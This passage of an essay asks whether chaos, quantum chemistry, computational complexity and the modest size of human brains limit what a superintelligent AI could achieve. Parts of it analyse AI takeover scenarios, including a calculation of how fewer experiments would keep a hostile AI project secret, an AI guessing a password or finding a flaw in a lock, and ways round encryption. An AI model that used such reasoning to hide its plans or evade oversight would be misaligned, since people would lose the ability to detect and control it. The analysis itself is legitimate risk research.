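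That last condition matters because the proof encodes a hard puzzle in the magnetic fields, and ordinary materials don't have a different field tuned to each atom. The proof also requires an accuracy that gets stricter as the material grows, and Schuch and Verstraete say that much lower accuracy usually suffices in practice. They prove a similar result for Hartree–Fock, an older approximate method, which is also intractable in the worst case. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) extends this to density functional theory with an approximate functional. Chemists run both methods every day and usually get an answer, so worst-case proofs are a poor guide to how hard it is to calculate silicon's behavior.

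There are also reasons to think that ordinary matter is easier. The best wavefunction methods, whose computing time rises steeply but not exponentially with the size of the molecule, match the measured energies of many small molecules to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). By comparison, breaking a typical chemical bond takes 50 to 100 kcal/mol. A quantum computer could in principle imitate the cooling of a crystal step by step, so a crystal that settles into its lowest-energy state within seconds of cooling can't be a worst case for such a machine. That argument doesn't apply to glasses and other materials that never settle into their lowest-energy state.

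### Approximations that a machine learned

In 2023, titotal was unsure whether machine learning would help. Most models at the time learned from the output of density functional theory and so inherited its errors. But titotal wrote that a better exchange–correlation term might improve accuracy.

That has since happened for molecules. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a neural network called Skala to fill in the missing term. They used about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from computationally demanding wavefunction calculations that are more accurate than density functional theory. Chemists had previously gained accuracy by adding ingredients that make the computation grow as N⁴ or faster. Skala keeps the growth at N³, and its weighted average error on a standard collection of 55 chemical tests is 2.8 kcal/mol,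 against 3.23 for the best of the more computationally demanding functionals in the comparison. Its average error is 0.92 kcal/mol for the energy needed to separate 183 small molecules into atoms.

Chemists aim for an accuracy of 1 kcal/mol because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five. Skala's average error on one standard set of barriers is 1.75 kcal/mol, which changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 19.

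The network has only 385,217 adjustable numbers, tiny by the standards of modern AI, and its accuracy improved as Luise and colleagues added more varied training data. People had searched for a better functional by hand for some 60 years. If a small network could outperform their functionals with the same amount of computation, those functionals were not close to the best possible.

Skala also works better than one might expect on solids, which were not in its training data. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 0.43 eV for the band gaps of 15 solids in its more careful set-up. LDA's error was 1.41 eV, and the best of the functionals that need more computation had an error of 0.40 eV. But the atomic spacings calculated with Skala for ten crystals were all too small,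 by 1.5 to 2 percent on average. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026), which tests Skala on molecules that have absorbed energy, likewise advises caution in using such functionals outside the domain they were trained on.

A neural network can also represent the wavefunction itself. It takes the positions of all the electrons and outputs a value of Ψ, so a few hundred thousand or a few million adjustable numbers replace the impossibly large table. The network needs no examples to learn from, because the average energy of any trial wavefunction is never below the true lowest energy, so training can work by pushing the energy down. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind used such a network, FermiNet, to calculate the energy of a nitrogen molecule as its two atoms move apart, which is a hard case for standard methods. FermiNet was clearly more accurate than coupled cluster, the usual benchmark. Such calculations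 still take a lot of computing power and mostly cover small systems. Pototschnig and colleagues list them among the methods that could supply the missing training data for solids.

### The protein precedent

Protein structure prediction is the best-known example of a problem that proved more tractable than feared. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and even simplified versions of the folding problem are intractable in the worst case. Yudkowsky says critics used to ask how a superintelligence could solve it without a computer the size of a planet. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a typical error of about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next best entry's error was nearly three times as large.

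AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades, rather than by simulating the folding. It compared each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because distant parts of a chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded shape. Evolution also favours chains that fold quickly and reliably, so natural proteins are far from the worst case.

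AlphaFold therefore avoided new experiments by getting far more out of old ones. It is a weaker precedent where no large archive of measurements exists. A predicted shape also omits the path the chain takes as it folds, how long folding takes, and what the protein will do among the thousands of other molecules in a cell. As titotal points out, predicting a protein's electrical behaviour would bring back the quantum problem that AlphaFold avoided, and laboratories use its predictions alongside experiments more than in place of them.

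### How well AI calculates already

Current AI systems are very good at calculation in the ordinary sense. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, including four on the electronic structure of matter. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of about $2.30, and 46 without web access. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts who set those problems then found errors in their own solutions.

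These problems had a definite answer and a known method. Finding a better approximation to the Schrödinger equation is a different kind of work, and Chandra and colleagues report that autonomous agents have so far made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents are also poor at dropping a problem that is too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. Still, for a few dollars a problem, agents can now apply the skills that go into inventing methods like stochastic GW, which used to take an expert days.

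The only problem that no agent solved required working backwards from a curve to the equation that had produced it. It also required a loose reading of the question, so this one failure isn't strong evidence of a weakness. But inferring a law from data can be impossible regardless of skill, because several laws may fit the data equally well.

### What no calculation supplies

Even a perfect solution of the Schrödinger equation for pure silicon would not give the exact band gap of a particular lump of silicon. As titotal observes, someone would also have to know the lump's impurities, temperature and pressure.

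Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a powerful mind could learn a lot from very little data. A civilisation of geniuses receives a few pictures from outside its simulated world, has years to think about each one, and works out the physics of the world outside. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one. titotal replied in an essay that a few frames of video can't determine the laws of physics, because too many different laws would produce the same pictures.

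A short calculation supports titotal. Three frames give three positions of the apple, which are enough to work out one acceleration, in pixels per frame per frame. Converting that to metres and seconds requires the scale of the picture and the frame rate, which the apple's motion doesn't reveal. Suppose the AI knows both, and the camera takes 30 frames a second. Gravity then makes the apple fall about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. General relativity changes Newton's prediction near the Earth's surface by roughly one part in a billion, so the two theories differ here by less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre.

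A single webcam image can hold millions of bits, more than enough for the one-line equations of general relativity, but almost all of those bits are about grass, light and apples. Yudkowsky's claim is also weaker than it first sounds, because a mind can consider a hypothesis long before it can tell whether the hypothesis is true. An AI with internet access could look up general relativity, as titotal says, but it can't look up the particular facts that nobody has written down.

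The 2023 essay illustrates this with an AI that chats with an employee for a week and must then guess the employee's password on the first try. The password has at most ten letters and digits. The essay gives the number of possible passwords as roughly 10¹⁴, which is about right for ten lower-case letters. Including capitals and digits makes 62 symbols and about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ possible passwords. Identifying one of them takes about 60 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates.

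If a machine chose the password at random, the chat contains none of its 60 bits, and intelligence helps no more than it does in predicting the toss of a fair coin. People rarely choose at random, so the chat does help. Suppose it narrows the field to 1,000 equally likely passwords. That supplies 50 of the 60 bits, but the first guess still fails 999 times out of 1,000. This conclusion depends heavily on the AI having only one guess. With one guess for each of 5,000 such employees, it would have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one right. It might also find a flaw in the lock and not need the password.

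In the essay's sharper version, the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. Somebody else named the cat 20 years ago, and nothing in the chat helps the AI work out the name. If one cat in a hundred has the most popular name, the best possible guess works 1 percent of the time, and a billion years of thought would not improve it. But the AI could ask what the cat was called. Information that is impossible to deduce is often easy to collect, but collecting it requires contact with the world.

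### Designing machines nobody has tested

The dispute over skipping experiments is sharpest for advanced nanotechnology, machines built with atomic precision. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could design such machines largely from existing knowledge and get them working with hardly any tests. In reply, titotal breaks one version of the plan into five steps and estimates a better than 99 percent chance that at least one of them can't practically be calculated well enough to work within the first few tries. titotal calls the verdicts on the individual steps guesses. Nobody knows how to calculate how difficult any of the steps is, or whether such machines are possible.

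Errors can build up when each step relies on an untested prediction about the one before. Suppose a design has nine steps, and each prediction is typically off by a factor of five. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final result is typically off by a factor of 5³, or 125. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 5⁹, or about two million. Errors from a single flawed method are often in the same direction, as when Skala underestimated the size of all ten crystals. An experiment after each step would stop the build-up, since the next prediction could start from a measured value. Chandra and colleagues saw a small example of this build-up in their linked problems on electronic structure, where one weaker model made a sign error early and carried it through the rest.

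But a designer has an advantage over a forecaster. The essay's band-gap challenge requires 1 percent accuracy for any given material, whereas an inventor can pick materials that are easy to predict and leave wide safety margins. Engineers build bridges this way without solving the Schrödinger equation for steel. Materials scientists already use rough calculations to discard most candidates, as titotal describes, and then make only the few that remain. Starting from 1,000 candidates, two rounds of calculation that each remove 90 percent would leave ten to test in the laboratory. A superintelligence could probably do this much better than people, and it might find simple regularities that they have missed.

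How far that would go depends on what existing data contain. Protein prediction relied on an archive of measured structures, and no such archive exists for machines that nobody has built. Calculations could replace the archive only if they were reliable for those machines' structures, and checking that takes experiments. A working design with no tests therefore looks very unlikely, but this doesn't show how many tests a superintelligence would need.

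titotal's main conclusion is that the need for experiments would slow an AI down and make its plans harder to keep secret. The essay doesn't claim that an AI could never take over, since other plans might need less calculation. The number of experiments therefore matters a great deal in a conflict. Suppose a project needs 100 rounds of experiments, one after another, and each takes a week and has a 2 percent chance of being noticed. The project takes about two years and has a 13 percent chance of staying secret. If better calculation cuts the number of rounds to ten, it takes ten weeks and has an 82 percent chance of staying secret.

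## Do computationally hard problems keep every mind at nearly the same level?

A planner with perfect information can still run out of time. A driver who must visit 20 addresses and return home can choose among about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ routes, and a 21st address multiplies that number by 21. Some critics of AI risk conclude that a far more intelligent machine would face the same limit as humans and get only slightly further. This limit is separate from chaos, which restricts what anyone can know.

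### How the cost of a problem grows

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, n. Finding a name in an unsorted list of n names takes about n steps, comparing every pair takes about n², and trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes about 2ⁿ. The table shows the largest problem of each kind that a computer running a billion steps a second can finish in about 12 days (10¹⁵ steps), and the largest that a computer a thousand times faster can finish in the same time.

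| Steps needed | Largest n | Largest n at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| n² | 32 million | 1 billion |
| n³ | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 2ⁿ | 49 | 59 |

The class *P* contains the problems that some method solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the input. *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one is slow. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard. So is 3-SAT, which asks whether some set of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions like "A or B or not C". Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

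### Naam's shrinking improvements

Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* applies this reasoning to an AI that designs its own successor. Most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and Naam thinks this is probably true of designing a mind. The essay's original version, which Gwern quotes, assumed that the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence wanted. It concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

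The 70 percent figure can't be right, because the AI could copy itself, as Gwern objects. The figure comes from dividing by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying by it. In Naam's corrected text, the new AI is about 40 percent more intelligent than its designer, and the one after that gains another 19 percent. Each factor is the square root of the one before (1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on), so the total improvement approaches a doubling.

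Even in the corrected model, the first AI is already twice as intelligent as its entire team, so the last one is four times as intelligent as the team. Most people would call that superintelligence. Naam is arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes godlike almost at once, and the model is a better argument against that than against machines far above human level.

The levelling-off also comes from an unstated assumption that every generation starts from scratch and gets the same amount of design time. Suppose designers build on earlier work, reaching intelligence x takes x² units of work in total, and a mind of intelligence x does x units a year. Going from 10 to 11 then takes 21 units and going from 100 to 101 takes 201, but each step takes about two years. The difficulty is still quadratic, yet intelligence rises steadily without ever levelling off. Nobody knows which assumptions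 fit the design of minds.

Naam also gives the real example of Intel, a chip maker that uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. The time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. This is fair evidence against a sudden takeoff, but doubling at a constant pace is exponential growth, whereas the quadratic model predicts a plateau.

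### From hard problems to weak machines in eight steps

Gwern reconstructs the wider argument, which runs from hard problems to the conclusion that AI will change little:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others.
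4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent therefore makes little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. AI as a whole will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts the logic but disputes the premises. Step 1 relies on worst-case results for methods that must always find the exact best answer. Real problems usually have structure that a program can use. Companies routinely run 3-SAT solvers to check software, and one planning program found a plan by solving a problem with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables, far too many to try every combination. Mathematicians have also found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities.

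An agent can do even better if it accepts a slightly imperfect answer. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible tour. They could tell without knowing the shortest tour because they could calculate a length that no tour can be shorter than. This refutes step 2 for any purpose where a near-perfect answer is good enough.

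The same example also partly supports the sceptics, because no superintelligence could shorten that tour by more than about a twentieth of one percent. When good approximations are easy to compute, a hard problem becomes manageable for everybody, including the less intelligent side. Extra intelligence should matter most on problems whose good approximate answers are hard to find.

Gwern's objection to step 3 is that complexity classes ignore constant factors. A method that takes n² steps and one that takes 1,000n² steps are in the same class, and careful programming and specialised chips can produce differences of that size. An AI could also acquire more computers. As the table above shows, the benefit depends on the type of problem. If a problem takes n² steps, a thousand times more computing power lets an AI handle a version 32 times larger, which is much more than the "slightly" in step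 3. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same increase adds only ten items, and a million times more computing power adds only twenty. An AI therefore can't get far on a truly exponential problem by brute force and needs a shortcut or an approximation.

Steps 4 and 5 fail in contests, where a narrow margin can decide the outcome. Gwern adds that success often depends on the product of several abilities, so someone who is 10 percent better at each of ten abilities gets 2.6 times the result. Step 7 doesn't account for how easily software can be copied. Training a champion Go player takes 15 years or more, while anyone with the hardware can copy a champion program in minutes.

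Gwern argues convincingly that complexity theory doesn't show AI to be weak. The argument that it does depends on all eight of its steps, so one false premise is enough to defeat it. But its conclusion could still be true, and some of the objections show only that a limit is unproven. P might equal NP, or a quantum computer might help, but neither possibility is evidence that an AI would find the shortcut. Gwern partly concedes this by saying that demonstrating a real limit would require a much more detailed analysis, from algorithms through resources to economic and military results. Showing that AI will be very powerful requires the same analysis.

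Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots need only better heuristics than ours. The remark rests on the fact that if P differs from NP, this limits every ordinary computer and probably every brain, so it doesn't show how far apart two of them are in ability. Humans don't solve NP-hard problems exactly either. They rely on rules of thumb from evolution and experience, and complexity theory has no theorem about how good those are.

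### Processes with no shortcut

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram describes a different obstacle, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. For many systems, the only general way to find out what will happen is to follow the system's rules step by step. A smarter mind would have to follow the same steps, though it might do so on a faster machine.

It is hard to tell from the outside which systems are like this. Suppose a triangle of cells starts with one black cell at the top, and each new cell is black if exactly one of the two cells above it is black. The pattern looks intricate, and working down to the billionth row takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ updates. But you can find the color of any one cell without working through the rows above it. You write its row number and its position in the row as binary numbers, counting both from zero, and the cell is black if every 1 in the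 position has a 1 in the same place in the row number. For a cell in the billionth row, this takes about 30 comparisons between pairs of digits.

Wolfram calls such shortcuts "pockets of computational reducibility" and argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many. Brains survive by using them, and science progresses by finding more. A bigger brain could hold more of them at once and so model the world more precisely. As an illustration, Wolfram says that human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, while a present-day neural network can easily contain millions of internal concepts, most of which have no name. It is unclear how many of these concepts are useful outside the network. Irreducibility limits how well some details can be predicted, but on Wolfram's account there is no reason to think that humans have found most of the shortcuts.

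Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued about irreducibility and the limits of intelligence during a four-hour episode of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in November 2024. According to New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), Wolfram said that he had long been used to computers smarter than himself, and that he regards the universe as smarter than he is too.

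Wolfram and Yudkowsky did not settle the matter. A listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, says that Wolfram eventually accepted that an AI would probably have some goal nobody intended, but did not share Yudkowsky's intuition that a powerful AI with an arbitrary goal would kill everyone. Wolfram compared the range of possible goals to the range of mollusc shells, each of which finds some place in its environment. A commenter on the account suspected that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on irreducibility at all.

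That suspicion seems right. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an AI steer events better than its opponents do, and if a process has no shortcuts, neither the AI nor its opponents can predict it without running it. If anything, irreducibility makes the danger harder to manage, because people may be able to find out how an AI behaves only by running it.

### Limits that held and limits that fell in autumn 2026

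Until recently, this debate had to rely on what human researchers had proved or failed to achieve. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled many questions about computational difficulty, and some of the answers supported each side.

The strongest support for a ceiling on what any mind can do comes from a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released the proof on 6 October among 372 major results. It implies that for many optimisation problems, guaranteeing even slightly better results than a standard method is NP-hard. One such problem, Max-Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point by coin toss puts half the links between the groups on average. A method that humans found in the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the best possible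 number. If P differs from NP, no efficient method can guarantee more, whether a human or a machine designs it.

Humans reached the limit on that task thirty years ago. But the theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible network, including the hardest. A cleverer method could still do better on the networks people meet in practice.

Other supposed limits have been disproved. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Experts widely believed that nobody could lower either exponent. An Anthropic model found a way to lower both, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up and strengthened the proof in *Truly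 Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The method adapts an older human technique for multiplying matrices to calculate only the entries it needs.

For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves 1.6 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Although the theorem proved the experts wrong, their view has so far held in practice.

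Their reasons for believing it matter more here than the size of the saving. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he trusted these hypotheses. He wrote that many people had tried and failed to beat the textbook methods, and that beyond this it was "just my opinion". Such evidence reflects human ability as much as the difficulty of the problem. Gasarch now suggests n^1.5 as the new barrier for 3SUM, at least until an AI finds a slightly faster algorithm.

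The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, was refuted in the same month. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of the company's refutation with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process. OpenAI's model independently found a similar result. About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an 18-page elementary proof. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that they wrote that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT had been invaluable.

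This has not made hard problems easy either. Voss (2026) says in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Lance Fortnow says in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for which the best exact method still takes about 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

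In November, an AI also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the standard way to divide limited resources among competing uses. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Mathematicians had wanted an algorithm like this for decades. Planners have long solved these problems quickly with methods that lack that guarantee, so the result may affect theory more than it affects planning.

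We now know how far the best human method for matrix multiplication was from the optimum. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes n³ steps by the school method, and by 2026 humans had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's system reached 2.25 in October, and seven weeks later it proved that no method can go lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. For tables with a million rows, the most any method can cut the steps below the human best is therefore roughly fivefold, again ignoring constant factors. Aaronson reports a similar result for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The best method since the 1960s took about N log N operations, and the minimum, for circuits of a standard kind, is about N times the square root of log N, which is about a fivefold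 saving at a billion data points.

Humans were thus within a small factor of the ceiling on several famous computing tasks, but much further behind at finding the proofs. Every problem in NP reduces to deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length, so step 3 would imply that the best prover is only slightly ahead of the rest. Yet within weeks AI systems settled dozens of questions that had occupied specialists for decades. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code, which she called "some alien craziness". The AI had better heuristics for the statements that mathematicians care about, as Aaronson's remark about robots would lead us to expect, and did not need a fast method for every problem in NP.

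Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof at once and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The results are weak evidence about tasks where feedback is slow or expensive.

### P versus NP, and hard problems as a defence

P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026. Maier describes a public attempt in which 117 AI agents had produced 457 machine-checked intermediate results after about twenty hours, without getting noticeably closer to an answer. Mathematicians have proved that three families of techniques can't settle the question.

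A closely related problem has been solved, however. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic version of the claim that P differs from NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this problem as a warm-up for the main one since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity that uses the same products as the determinant of a matrix but adds them all instead of subtracting some. The proofs show that the permanent, unlike the determinant, has no efficient circuits of additions and multiplications. Two days later, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

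Such a proof would limit every mind that uses an ordinary computer. In a conflict, that limit would often help the weaker side. Encryption is the clearest example. A laptop can encrypt a file with a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A trillion computers, each testing a trillion keys a second for as long as the universe has existed, would get through less than one part in 10³⁵ of them. If the cipher has no shortcut, greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker guess the key.

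P ≠ NP would not rule out shortcuts for breaking today's ciphers, because it concerns the worst case and a cipher has to be hard to break nearly every time. Aaronson expects AI to find algorithms that break some of the systems now in use. He is "virtually certain" that AI companies already have unpublished results in this area, though he doesn't know what they are. Basu and Sabin (2026) report similar talk in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

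An attacker may not need any of this. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show how the US National Security Agency gets at encrypted information. The methods Gwern lists include intercepting computers in the post to add hardware, planting weaknesses in software, stealing keys and tapping cables. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. The rest depends on mistakes in programs, machines and organisations, where a more skilful attacker has an advantage.

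## What does the achievement of human brains on modest resources show?

Chaos, quantum mechanics and computational complexity limit people too, and people have achieved a great deal anyway. Many of those who expect powerful AI start from that record. Their argument runs like this:

1. The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, runs on about 20 watts, and evolved for foraging and for dealing with other people.
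2. People with such brains have reached the Moon and built nuclear power stations.
3. The world therefore yields a great deal to general intelligence, even when the brain is small and evolved for other work.
4. Nothing suggests that the yield stops at the human level.
5. A more intelligent machine could therefore probably achieve much more.

The first two steps are facts. Critics dispute step 3 by crediting accumulated culture instead of intelligence, and step 4 by arguing that people have already made the easy discoveries.

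The human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's according to Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, and about four times according to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* reports that a human's cortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened, and a chimpanzee's only one. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight and burns 20 percent of its calories at rest, according to the same magazine's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. An adult at rest uses 80 to 100 watts, so the brain uses 16 to 20 watts.

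A machine can use far more power than a brain. A data centre drawing one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will be much more energy-efficient than people, if at all. But even if an AI needed a thousand times as much power as a brain, that data centre could run 50,000 copies of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares open their 2025 book with the popular version of the argument, in a chapter called *Humanity's Special Power*. In an online supplement, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can go miles deep, yet people have built machines that carry them faster and deeper. They argue that this skill must come from a general ability to learn, since our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. *The Problem*, a short statement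 from MIRI, adds that we should expect room for improvement, because evolution did not shape brains for science and people are far from optimal at basic parts of it, such as mental arithmetic.

### What the fossils say about returns

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper looks to human evolution for evidence on step 4. The path from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, to modern humans required a brain about four times larger and better ways of using it. Yudkowsky thinks the better ways of using it account for most of the gain in intelligence, since evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If steady gains in intelligence required exponentially more computing power, as some sceptics say, the same path might have required a brain a hundred times larger.

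A second piece of evidence comes from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were hardly useful, natural selection would preserve the saving and brains would shrink, much as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew, so the benefits of more brain must have outweighed the drawbacks during that time.

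The timing of human evolution is weaker evidence. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took 1.8 million. Steeply diminishing returns should have made the later step much slower. But nobody can show that the two steps brought equal gains in intelligence, and natural selection may have acted more strongly on brains over time, as Yudkowsky acknowledges.

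However, Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, which suggests that larger brains have brought little advantage in recent evolution. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the returns to larger brains have levelled off. But these are returns in surviving children, which can differ greatly from returns in achievement. John von Neumann, for example, had only one child, though many colleagues considered him the cleverest person they had ever met.

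Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that natural selection can't detect gains beyond human intelligence, so nothing smarter can ever evolve. Even if so, this limits only what evolution can produce, because engineers can select for whatever they like. Brain tissue also has limits. Communication between neurons uses four fifths of the human cortex's energy, and the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. That helps explain why brains have stayed small, but computers have different wiring and power supplies.

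### Brains or culture?

Barak and Edelman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, stress that people's power has grown enormously while their brains have hardly changed. They infer that the ability to pass on knowledge may matter more than individual intelligence. They say Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on. They credit the Scientific Revolution with a 10,000-fold increase in economic output. That figure is too high for the period since 1500. Historical estimates suggest output has grown a few hundredfold since then, which includes the effect of a roughly 17-fold rise in population. But bigger brains can't explain even this smaller increase.

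The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour, but they did not know all the steps that made it safe to live on, and both died. They were intelligent, had a strong motive and had several weeks to work on the problem, yet they did not work out the method that the Yandruwandha had inherited.

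Experiments also support the role of culture. In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning from others. Young children's brains are still developing, so the result doesn't rule out an individual advantage in human adults.

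Vinding concludes that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a bad guide to AI. Humans developed symbolic language and cumulative technology, which chimpanzees almost entirely lack, and Vinding calls this a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated".

Human achievement has grown while brains stayed the same, but this doesn't show that better brains would add nothing. Achievement might equal intelligence multiplied by accumulated knowledge, or it might be proportional to knowledge alone once a species is clever enough to accumulate any. If intelligence stays at 1 while knowledge rises from 1 to 1,000, achievement grows a thousandfold either way. If intelligence then doubles, achievement doubles under the first assumption and stays the same under the second. We can't tell from history which is right, because human intelligence has not varied enough over time.

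Differences between people who share a culture are some evidence for the first assumption. Newton's contemporaries had the same books he did. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although people differ only modestly in brain size and education. But credit for discoveries exaggerates such gaps. Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would have had it without Newton.

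Yudkowsky replies that culture and intelligence depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Humans may also be only just over the threshold for culture, since they share knowledge slowly through speech and writing and can't copy skills directly.

The paper also gives a counterargument, which models a civilisation's thinking power as the number of its thinkers multiplied by the share of their knowledge that they pass on. A hundred million people who pass on 1 percent would score a million, while a thousand machines that pass on everything would score a thousand. The machines' better sharing wouldn't make up for their small numbers.

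### What a machine would inherit

The argument from culture is weaker evidence of a limit on AI than it first seems, because AI starts with much of that culture. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written. Their numbers can also grow quickly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) notes that a human takes about 20 years to become an adult, but an AI can be copied almost instantly. The copy has everything the original had learned.

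*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how fast the number of AI workers could grow. In early 2025, the computing hardware available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and running a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times more efficient each year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. If the trends continued for two years after AI research effort matched human effort, AI research effort would grow more than 600-fold in that time. This is an extrapolation, and a shortage of chips or electricity could stop the growth.

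Large numbers help only if the workers combine well. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Yudkowsky uses this match to argue that human groups scale badly, and he expects machines to scale better. Some human knowledge is missing from books. Yudkowsky suspects that good science depends partly on rare lineages of experts whose skills nobody knows how to teach systematically. An AI might have to learn such skills through practice, but once one copy had learned them, the others could have them too.

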